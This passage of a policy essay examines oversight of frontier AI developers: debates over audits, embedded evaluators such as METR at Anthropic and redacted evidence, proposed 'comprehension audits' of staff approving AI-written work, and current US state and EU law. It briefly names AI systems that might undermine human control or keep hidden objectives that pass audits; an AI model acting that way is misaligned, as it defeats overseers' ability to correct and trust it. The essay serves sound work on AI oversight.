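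Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An overseer set up now might force everyone to use bad tests. This objection is strong for hidden objectives and loss of control, but much weaker for dosing errors, because auditors already know how to count them.

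### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Another proposal is to place evaluators inside the companies. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring leading developers to do this. Anthropic had already begun doing so voluntarily. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, said METR would publish its results, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture's independence is harder to judge because it is also a commercial partner of Anthropic.

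An embedded evaluator can see unreleased models and watch decisions being made, so this design greatly reduces the problems caused by sampling, narrow scopes and outdated results. But the public may not see the evidence behind the evaluator's conclusions. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could publish its overall conclusions. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

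Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers need the redacted evidence to decide which estimate to believe; otherwise they have to trust METR.

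METR is easier to trust because it disagrees with the company in public. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A management system auditor could check that such a threshold existed and that somebody had compared the models with it, whereas METR gave an opinion on whether the comparison was right.

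### Auditing what staff understand

Embedded evaluators will learn little from interviews if the staff don't understand their own work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a growing danger, because AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported in August that Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request. A person supervised and approved the result, but could do so without understanding it.

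One proposal is a "comprehension audit", which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and questions the people responsible, who may not use AI during the meeting. Together, the team must show a deep understanding of the design and a good grasp of the results. If they fail, work on that piece stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything.

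Questioning selected staff addresses a weakness of record checks. Ten minutes of questions can show whether the person who approved a piece of code knew what it did, whereas a signature on the code review shows only that they approved it. Staff might also pay more attention if they know they could be picked. Regulators already test what nuclear plant operators know.

But people can understand a design thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it is safe. The audit also requires only limited knowledge of a model's internals and of why it behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry has more. A model could therefore have a hidden objective even if everyone passed the audit. The audit would slow development too. A company whose competitors accept AI-written work without reading it would be reluctant to stop a project over an oral examination, so the audit would probably have to be required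 by law or by an agreement among companies.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all have laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. As of December 2026, none of the three requires a general outside audit of the company, licensed verifiers, embedded evaluators or comprehension audits.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and say how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved before a new model's release. A developer that used hardly any could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence went further in one respect by pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not legally binding.

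The EU comes closest to joining process audits to model testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial tests, but lets the developers do this work themselves. The accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators as well. The code makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for companies that search properly but can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the model for that purpose, a power no certifier of management systems has.
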